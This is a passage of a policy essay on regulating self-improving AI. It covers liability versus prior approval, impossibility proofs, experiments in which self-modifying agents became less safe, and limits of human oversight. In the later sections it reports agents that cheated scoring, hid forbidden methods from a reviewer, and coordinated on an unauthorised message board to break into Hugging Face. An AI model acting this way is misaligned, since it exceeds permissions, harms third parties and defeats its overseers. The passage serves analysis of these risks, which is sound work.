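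Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, described the incentives differently that day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He doubted that companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of their shares instead. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. Johnson's response to the executives who wanted to slow down was "that's fine", as quoted in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, but Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down.

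Both sides had political reasons for their positions. Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. Democrats were weeks away from an election in which more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that Hakeem Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as Speaker in January. Trump can still veto what they pass.

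### How far constitutions protect business

A legislature that rejects these arguments may still be limited by a constitution that protects business. In Europe and the United States, that protection allows a great deal of regulation.

Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business, but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The Court of Justice of the EU examined how much this protects in *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). The pay-television company Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. An EU directive allowed other broadcasters to use short extracts in their news programmes, and limited Sky's compensation to the extra cost of giving them access, which was nothing. Sky objected that it had spent millions on the rights. The Court agreed that the directive restricted Sky's freedom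 to conduct a business, but held that this freedom is not absolute and that legislators could prioritise the public's access to information.

The judgment still requires legislators to keep a restriction proportionate, so it must serve its purpose and go no further than necessary. The Court gave weight to how narrow the directive was. The extracts had to be short and could appear only in general news programmes, and Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights. A licence for the few companies that let frontier models build their successors would therefore be easier to defend than a licence for every program that updates itself. National courts may be stricter. *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information*, an annotation of the judgment, notes a remarkable difference from the case law of the Austrian and German constitutional courts.

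The US Constitution has no clause on business freedom, but for about three decades the Supreme Court often ruled as if it did. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week, because it interfered with the liberty of bakers and their employers to make contracts. The Court turned away from this doctrine in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), when it upheld a minimum wage for women. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), it upheld an Oklahoma law that barred opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices conceded that this requirement might often be needless and wasteful, but left that judgment to the legislature. By that standard, Congress could require a licence for self-improving AI on fairly thin evidence, and a company that thought the rule unwise would have to persuade Congress,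 not a judge, to change it.

Companies have a better constitutional argument when a rule restricts what they publish. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted posting the code on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that programmers express ideas in source code, and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained speech in advance. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code.

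In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a publisher who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed. After these cases, Congress would find it hard to require a licence for an article, or perhaps for source code, that explains how an agent can improve itself. The cases are much less helpful to a company that wants to run such an agent on its own chips, because running a program is conduct. Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify. Programmers do not read weights to learn each other's ideas, so the reasoning in Bernstein's case does not apply well to weights.

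### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The constitutional cases show that legislators may require permission, but not when they should. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed a way to decide in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which appeared in a law journal the following year. He compared liability with safety rules that a company must follow before any accident. Four considerations determine which works better:

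- Who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its product can choose precautions to suit it, and liability gives it a reason to do so. A regulator who knows less will often ask for too much or too little.
- Whether the company could pay for all the harm. If it could not, it has too little reason to prevent the part it would never pay for.
- Whether anyone would sue. Victims may not know who caused the harm, or each may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.
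- What the system costs to run. Courts have work to do only after an accident, but a regulator has to check companies that never cause one.

Shavell thought real legal systems follow this pattern fairly well, using liability for ordinary accidents and safety rules for serious hazards to health or the environment. Most software failures are ordinary accidents. When a booking program loses a dentist's appointments, the dentist knows who sold it, the maker knows the code better than any official, and the loss is small compared with the maker's assets.

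In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put the comparison into mathematical form. Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident would cause harm *h*. Society does best when the total cost, *x + p(x)h*, is as low as possible. The company has assets *y* and faces a probability *q* that someone will sue, so it minimises a different sum:

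*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. The two sums match only when a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company spends too little on precautions.

The regulator in the model has a different weakness. It knows the average harm companies might do but not how much each one might do, so it sets a single standard, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Shavell found that combining a standard with liability usually works best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies have very few assets or victims hardly ever sue, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

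### A trillion-dollar risk

Suppose an AI company's work carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. On average, that costs society $1 billion a year. The company could remove the risk by spending $300 million a year, so society would gain $700 million a year if it did. But the company is worth only $100 billion. Its owners cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards, so their expected loss is $100 million a year. A company that considers only its own money will not spend $300 million to avoid losing $100 million.

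Trump was right that the executives' companies are at stake, but a company's owners can lose no more than the company itself, even when lost customers and a collapse in the share price are added to damages. In the example, the owners have no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one.

The result depends on the numbers. Each row below changes the original example only as stated. In every row, the precautions cost $300 million a year and remove the whole risk.

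| Change to the example | Society's expected loss per year | Company's expected loss per year | Does the company pay for precautions? | Are they worth the cost to society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $100 million | No | Yes |
| Company worth $2 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Company worth $2 trillion, with a 20% chance of having to pay | $1 billion | $200 million | No | Yes |
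| Harm of $50 billion, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 | $500 million | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million | No | No |

Very large companies thus have better incentives than small ones, provided that they expect to pay. In *Liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell explains that courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If victims succeed only half the time, double damages restore the incentive. Higher damages do not help when the company lacks the money to pay them. Legislators could instead require companies to hold minimum assets. In the original example, a company would need $300 billion before the precautions were worth buying.

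The calculation assumes that the company cares only about money, but an executive who believes that an accident could kill everyone, including their own family, also has a personal reason to be cautious. This is probably the best argument for trusting executives. The argument is weaker for an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary, or who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway.

A regulator may not do better. Nobody knows the real probability, and the last row of the table shows that a tenfold error can make a worthwhile rule wasteful. The regulator may also choose the wrong precautions. If the $300 million bought measures that removed only a fifth of the risk, society would save $200 million a year, less than it spent. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* adds that lawsuits may work better for very unlikely events, because regulation is slow and expensive to create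 and enforce. That is a good reason not to write rules for thousands of small, remote risks. In the original example, though, administration would have to cost $700 million a year to cancel out the benefit.

### What self-improvement changes

The trillion-dollar example does not involve self-improvement. A company whose unchanging model could help attackers shut down power grids would have the same reason to spend too little on safety, and so would a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses. Companies' inability to pay for such harm supports safety rules wherever the possible harm far exceeds their assets, so a law that covered only self-improving systems would miss many of these cases. Self-improvement matters to this argument only if it makes very large harm more likely.

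Self-improvement most directly affects how much a company knows about its own software. A company whose engineers wrote a program knows far more about it than an official does, but that advantage shrinks as AI takes over the design. The official does not gain the understanding that the company loses. In an extension of his model, Shavell considers a regulator who knows something about the risk that companies do not, and whose rules can therefore correct their underestimates. To get that knowledge, a regulator would have to run its own tests or examine a company's records, as METR's evaluators did at Anthropic. The company's loss of foresight weakens the case for leaving it alone, but without such access a regulator would still not know what to require.

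Self-improvement could also make harm harder to trace to the company, and lawsuits less likely to succeed. When courts decide whether a company was careless, they ask how carefully it carried out an activity, but seldom whether it should have done less of it. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to judge in this way. A laboratory might test each new model properly, and so avoid liability, while running fifty rounds of improvement in a year when five would have been wiser.

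The administrative work of prior approval is a reason to let companies release software without permission. A regulator who must approve each version makes one decision a year if the product changes annually, and 365 if it retrains every night. The faster a system changes itself, the more work prior approval takes and the sooner each approval goes out of date.

The first premise is therefore only partly right. A maker's foresight and ability to pay help justify selling software without permission, but so does the fact that most software can do little damage.

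## Whether self-improvement makes a system unpredictable

The argument's second premise is that makers are less able to predict what a product will do once it changes itself. Their predictions can fail in three ways, and self-improvement does not make all of them worse.

A maker may be unable to predict a system's next output. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even a model that never changes can give different answers to the same question. A maker may also not know how often the system does harm, but testing can help estimate the rate. If testers run 3,000 typical tasks and none ends in harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, as long as customers use the system for similar tasks. Finally, a maker may not know whether a property found in testing, such as a low rate of harm, will still hold after the next change to the system.

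Regulators can usually tolerate unpredictable outputs, but they need to know how often harm occurs and how bad it is. Similarly, an insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it can set a sensible premium because it knows roughly how many will. A rate of harm that testers measured in March is useful in June only if any changes to the system since then haven't affected it. For a regulator of self-improving systems, the most important of the three is therefore whether tested properties persist as the system changes.

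Tests are weak evidence about rare disasters even when a system never changes. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A mathematical proof could in principle do better, because it would cover cases that nobody has tried.

### What the impossibility proofs show

In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church separately proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If someone claimed to have such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

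Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing a negative number. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to dangerous AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They generously assumed that people could express a perfectly reliable set of safety controls in exact code. They then described a program that runs another program in isolation and then takes a harmful action, so it does harm only if the other program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such a combination does harm could also tell whether any program stops, which Turing and Church had shown to be impossible. The researchers concluded that no control can block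 a superintelligence in exactly the cases where it would harm people, assuming that it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

The proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. Someone may still be able to prove a particular program safe, which is easy for one that prints the date and stops. A checker could also reject every program it cannot prove safe. It would reject some harmless programs but never approve a dangerous one. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted kinds of programs, for example in train scheduling. They doubt that such restrictions could suit a superintelligence, because people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a judgment about what people would want, and the theorem does not depend on it.

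*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) agrees with earlier work that exact evaluation is possible for models with a restricted design and inputs of fixed length. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose to build AI from operations that engineers have already proved safe, and to require that it always finish running in a finite time. The guarantee would then come from the design, whereas developers of frontier models train a model first and examine it afterwards.

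Companies would struggle to prove their models safe even if Rice's theorem did not exist, and practical obstacles explain more of the difficulty than the theorem does. Even very small programs can be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a theoretical computer with five working states that stops only after 47,176,870 steps, and another with six that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps. A frontier model is vastly larger, and nobody has an exact definition of harm to check it against.

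Rice's theorem also gives no reason to single out self-improving AI, since it applies equally to programs that never change. Two papers offer more direct links between the theorem and self-improvement. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will stay safe while it modifies itself without restriction. It adds that such systems are not necessarily unsafe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate that should approve a successor only if it is better than the current version. The paper constructs a successor that checks the gate's decision, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. This formalises the familiar worry that an AI could recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. The paper also describes how to restore guarantees under certain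 conditions.

These results concern unrestricted self-modification. This matters to a regulator because a company can restrict which parts of a system may change and how. If the company allows only changes from a short list that engineers have proved harmless, the theorems do not prevent it from knowing that the system will stay safe.

### Why a test covers only one version

Without a proof, regulators have to rely on tests, and a test result describes the version testers ran. When a programmer changes the tax table in a payroll program, she can see which parts of the program use it and be fairly sure that the holiday calendar still works. An engineer cannot trace the effects of a change to a model's weights this way. She can read a change to the model's harness, but may still not foresee how the model will respond to it. The old test result remains evidence about the new version, but it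 becomes weaker with each change.

Suppose that each revision of a system keeps a certain safety property with probability 0.99, independently of the other revisions. The chance that the property survives 100 revisions is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table shows how much this chance depends on the probability for each revision.

| Chance that one revision keeps the property | After 10 revisions | After 50 | After 100 | After 365 |
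|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 69% |

A developer who wants a 95% chance of keeping the property through 100 revisions needs each revision to keep it with a probability of about 0.9995. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to gradual decline. If a system's compliance with safety rules falls by 1% each generation, it falls by about 40% over 50 generations, although no single step would look alarming.

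But revisions are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same process. Suppose half of all systems improve through a process that never threatens the property, while the other half use one with a 2% chance of losing it at each revision. A system picked at random still has a 1% chance of losing the property at its first revision. After 100 revisions, however, about 57% of all systems would still have it, rather than the 37% expected if revisions were independent, but only 13% of the systems using the riskier process would.

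The risk can also grow over time. Developers and automated searches keep the versions that score best, so if safety rules lower a system's score and the score doesn't measure safety, they will tend to keep versions without those rules. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that the decline in safety may look manageable until it passes a threshold, after which safety collapses.

If a developer tests every revision, catches nine in ten losses and discards those versions, the property's chance of surviving 100 accepted revisions rises from 37% to about 90%. This assumes that the tests' mistakes are also independent, which they aren't if a test misses the same kind of loss every time.

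### Agents that became less safe as they learned

The probabilities in the table are invented, but several experiments have measured how agents' safety changes when they modify themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or working procedures. In the memory experiment, a programming agent worked on software repairs for three rounds and recorded strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. When the researchers gave it the recorded strategies, without changing the model's weights, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

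In another of their experiments, an automated search spent 20 rounds improving the procedure by which a system wrote code. The best procedure made three separate attempts and chose among the results. But the final step tended to select the most detailed answer, even when the request was harmful, and the system's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. An engineer could have read the entire change and still not expected this effect.

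Safety did not always decline in the same way. A model that set itself programming tasks and trained on them became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. A simulated customer service agent was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe by round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The researchers used only ten test queries at a time, so the exact course is uncertain, but a constant 1% risk per revision describes neither case well.

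Simple remedies only partly helped. When the researchers told the programming agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Longer instructions can also affect a model's behaviour, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the content of the memories caused the decline. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length. Agents collected memories from harmless tasks only, then received harmful web-browsing tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without memories, 51% with them, and 38% with extra instructions of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

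All seven models in the study became less safe, probably because their memories recorded how to finish tasks but not when to refuse. None returned to its starting level of safety during the experiment. Memories of refusals reduced the harm, but they also led the agents to refuse harmless requests.

The most dramatic comparison comes from *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. It also needs the most caution, because the researchers deliberately searched for safety tests that the unchanged assistants passed. Unchanged copies therefore failed none of the 720 tests, while the assistants that changed themselves failed 316.

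A fairer comparison includes every test the researchers tried along the way. The changing assistants failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%), and the unchanged ones failed 833 times (24%). Even these tests came from a search for failures, which may exaggerate the difference. In 514 cases only the changing assistant failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did, so self-change introduced about twice as many failures as it prevented. In one harmful change, an assistant built a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

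In the 720 selected tests, the changing assistants also completed more tasks, 47% compared with 36%. Companies therefore have a reason to allow such changes despite the risk. These experiments used AI judges to decide what counted as safe, and mostly tested changes to the harness. They provide little direct evidence about a laboratory that trains a new frontier model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

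Changing a model's weights can affect behaviour unrelated to the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave models extra training on code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Most of this misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. The models apparently learned something about what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write code.

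*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that extra training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. Researchers have found this effect in many families of models, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), but its cause is still disputed and the scores depend substantially on which AI model judges the answers.

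These experiments show that we cannot reliably predict a change's effects from its subject, whether a person or an AI makes the change. People selected the training examples, and selected bad ones, so the results do not show that a model will go wrong when it trains itself.

The effects are partly predictable, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well its answers to particular questions would hold up afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a pattern of internal activity throughout the training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. If methods like these worked on frontier models, makers could foresee more of a system's behaviour than the premise implies.

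### Loops that made models safer

Self-improvement can also make a system safer when the process selects for safety. The ReSI method of Zheng and colleagues repeatedly attacks a model and retrains it to resist. Each new version must meet fixed criteria: it must be safer than the current one, follow instructions about as well as the original model, and not refuse too many harmless requests. If no version passes, the loop stops. Across four models, ReSI reduced the average success rate of an attack method not used in training from 86% to 31%, the opposite of the trend in the memory experiments. The best frontier model in the comparison had a rate of 57%.

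AI agents can also look for training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Each proposed method trained a small model for about half an hour. The best methods reduced all ten kinds, including on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

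The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI can help make AI safe.

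In one trial that came closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours of this work, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments as cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, an agent had tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, though they acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, so the study does not show how long a safety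 improvement lasts.

It also depended on having tests for known problems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues similarly report in their survey of self-improvement research that self-training works when a computer can check the answers and gets worse when it cannot. Developers can protect a safety property by testing every version for it and rejecting those that fail, but this does not protect a property that nobody has thought to measure.

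### Outcomes that nobody knows how to predict

The experiments concern systems that people can still test. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers what might happen if recursive self-improvement (RSI) took off. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that had to list conditions for going ahead with RSI. Suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind.

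Self-improvement might stall, or it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still worked mostly in the digital world. It might instead produce AI that ran factories and robots directly, but for reasons people could understand. Conitzer also takes seriously an AI whose concepts would be beyond people altogether. Asking people for feedback on its plans would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He knows of no good way to tell which outcome is likely, and precautions that suit one may be useless in another. Better computer security, for example, would do little about an AI that people could not understand.

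He does not think automating safety research solves the problem. If people hand all of this research to an AI, building that AI is their last safety work, and they have to get it right without understanding the dangers the AI is meant to handle.

Conitzer then uses game theory to ask when two developers would each start RSI. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1, and each process that either developer starts causes an expected harm of *r* to both. Starting therefore changes a developer's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does, so each will start if *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above ½. When *r* is between ½ and 1, each developer therefore has a reason to start, even though both would prefer that neither did. When *r* is above 1, starting leaves a developer worse off even if it cares only about itself.

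The answer changes if a second process adds no risk, for example because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does. With *r* above 1, neither developer would want to start alone, but if one expects the other to start, it may as well start too and collect the benefit. Developers would need to estimate *r* to know which situation they are in, and they cannot estimate it well without some way to predict what RSI would lead to. Conitzer concludes that nobody can claim RSI is safe while its risks remain so poorly understood.

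That conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker than a finding that RSI is dangerous. Its practical effect depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Adam Thierer's approach, people who want to stop a technology must show serious harm, so uncertainty favors the company. It favors the company's opponents if the company must first show that its work is safe. The argument also barely applies to an agent that rewrites its search tool, because people can list what that tool can reach and test it.

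### Programs, drugs and employees

Critics can object that society already accepts plenty of unpredictability. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and cannot even prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war. People use their phones anyway because experience has made them confident enough. Doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing which patients will react badly, and employers hire people whose decisions they cannot foresee.

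The objection works well against the claim that unpredictable outputs alone justify special rules, but less well against the concern about tested properties. Patients react differently to the same drug, but each tablet should contain the substance that researchers tested, so the trial results still apply years later. A manufacturer that alters the drug may have to return to the regulator. Large programs do change, but engineers can rerun their tests before each release.

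An AI model can lose a safety property when engineers retrain it, just as a self-improving model can when it changes itself. But retraining usually ends in a new version, which gives the engineers an obvious point at which to test it. An agent that updates its memory after every task has no obvious point for testing unless its maker creates one. The maker may also never see the experiences that changed the agent, and so may not know what to test for. A rule that required new tests after significant changes would address this problem whether a person or an AI had made the change.

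Employees are a harder comparison, because they also learn from experience and nobody re-examines most of them after each lesson. But people usually change slowly, and employers have long experience of how they change. One employee's bad habit affects only their own work at first, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of an agent with the same fault. In jobs where a mistake could kill many people, regulators do require repeated testing. Airline pilots, for example, have to pass regular checks throughout their careers.

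## Whether people can still oversee a system that changes itself

The argument's third premise is that a system becomes harder to oversee once it changes itself. To oversee a system, people must be able to see what it does, understand it and stop it in time, and they must have the authority to act. A company that lacks just one of these four things can lose control, so a rule that protects only one, such as the authority to press a stop button, may achieve little.

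In the earlier example, a programming agent writes itself a better search tool. The agent's maker sees the change only if the software records it and someone reads the record. An engineer then has to realize that the new tool can also reach a customer database, and she has to realize it before the agent copies the data. Even then, she may be unable to stop the copying in time if the only person allowed to halt the agent is a director who is on a long flight.

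Self-improvement most directly makes a system harder to understand, because each change adds something that no person wrote. It also leaves people less time to learn how each version behaves before another replaces it. A company can still see what its agents do if it keeps records that the agents cannot edit. The authority to stop a system hardly depends on the technology. The company decides who has that authority, and whether it will support an employee who halts an expensive training run over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

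### How much people can check

People can approve every step in advance, supervise the system as it runs, with the right to stop it, or review its work afterwards. Approving every step gives them the most control, but it quickly becomes impractical.

Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents run at once on one of its internal platforms. As an illustration, suppose that each agent takes one consequential action an hour, such as changing shared code, and that a person needs five minutes to review it. Reviewing the resulting 720,000 actions a day would take 60,000 hours, which is a day's work for 7,500 people working eight hours each. If each review took one minute, 1,500 people would be enough.

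Suppose also that one action in 10,000 is harmful, or 72 a day. The table compares three ways of dealing with them, again using invented figures.

| Form of oversight | People needed each day | Harmful actions that go ahead each day |
|---|---|---|
| People approve every action in advance | 7,500 | None, if they make no mistakes |
| Software holds back 1% of actions for people to check, including nine in ten of the harmful ones | 75 | About 7 |
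| People review 1,000 random actions the next day | About 10 | 72 |

Reviewing a random sample of the system's actions has about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one on any given day, and about a 95% chance over a month. By then, more than 2,000 harmful actions would have gone ahead. That may be acceptable for faulty code that engineers can replace, but not for leaked medical records.

Supervision looks like a good compromise in the table because the software catches nine in ten harmful actions. But if the company uses an AI model to choose which actions to hold back, and that model has the same blind spots as the agents, people may never see the actions that matter most.

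Approving only the changes that agents make to themselves would take much less work than approving every action, because agents act far more often than they need to change. A company can also make agents propose changes to a shared version instead of letting each one alter its own copy. A reviewer could then spend a whole day on a change that 30,000 agents will use. The National Law Review article similarly recommends documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor. A company could manage this much review, but its reviewers would still have to understand the changes they were approving.

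### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a law from 2024 whose rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, sets out what human oversight should involve. It requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

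- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do these things. Article 14 requires human approval of individual results only when a system identifies people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. Two qualified people must then usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

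A system is high-risk under the Act mainly because of its use, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Article 14 would apply to a bank's scoring system that retrained itself. It probably would not apply to a laboratory that uses agents to write training code, the kind of self-improvement that worries people most, because this is not a listed use and the Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. General-purpose models have separate rules.

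Even where a human oversight requirement applies, meeting it doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the system's decisions. A provider can give a loan officer clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and a button that reverses the decision, but the officer can still approve 200 loans in a morning without reading any of the explanations.

### How review becomes a formality

At most software companies, a colleague reads each proposed code change before it is merged into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues, examines how AI affected this practice at a medium-sized company, using 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had asked the developers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged changes, within a year.

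The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. By then it labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed increased roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while about half of all changes continued to get a human approval without comment. Although a silent approval can follow a careful reading, the typical reviewer silently approved about twice as many changes as before, while still commenting on about three a month.

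Several measures of quality did not get worse. The company accepted about the same share of changes as before, and the share that reversed earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author.

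He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents, and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also reverse a bad change only after someone notices the problem, and people at this company were examining a smaller share of the code.

The company's target counted merged changes, and reviewers were delaying them. Late in the study, the company began to let AI approve some changes automatically. It made ordinary business software, and its AI tools did not improve themselves, but a laboratory where AI writes most of the code could lose human review in the same way, without any manager deciding to end it.

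Evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the typical gap between these and AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who submits a change more than whether AI wrote it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes.

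*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted changes without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny for such changes than core members did, the opposite of what a cautious project would do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

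OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their instructions, but carried on.

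OpenAI's technical report says that staff had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, but the employees on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service. Staff investigated, found that the agents had gained administrator access to the service, and took it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave each other messages.

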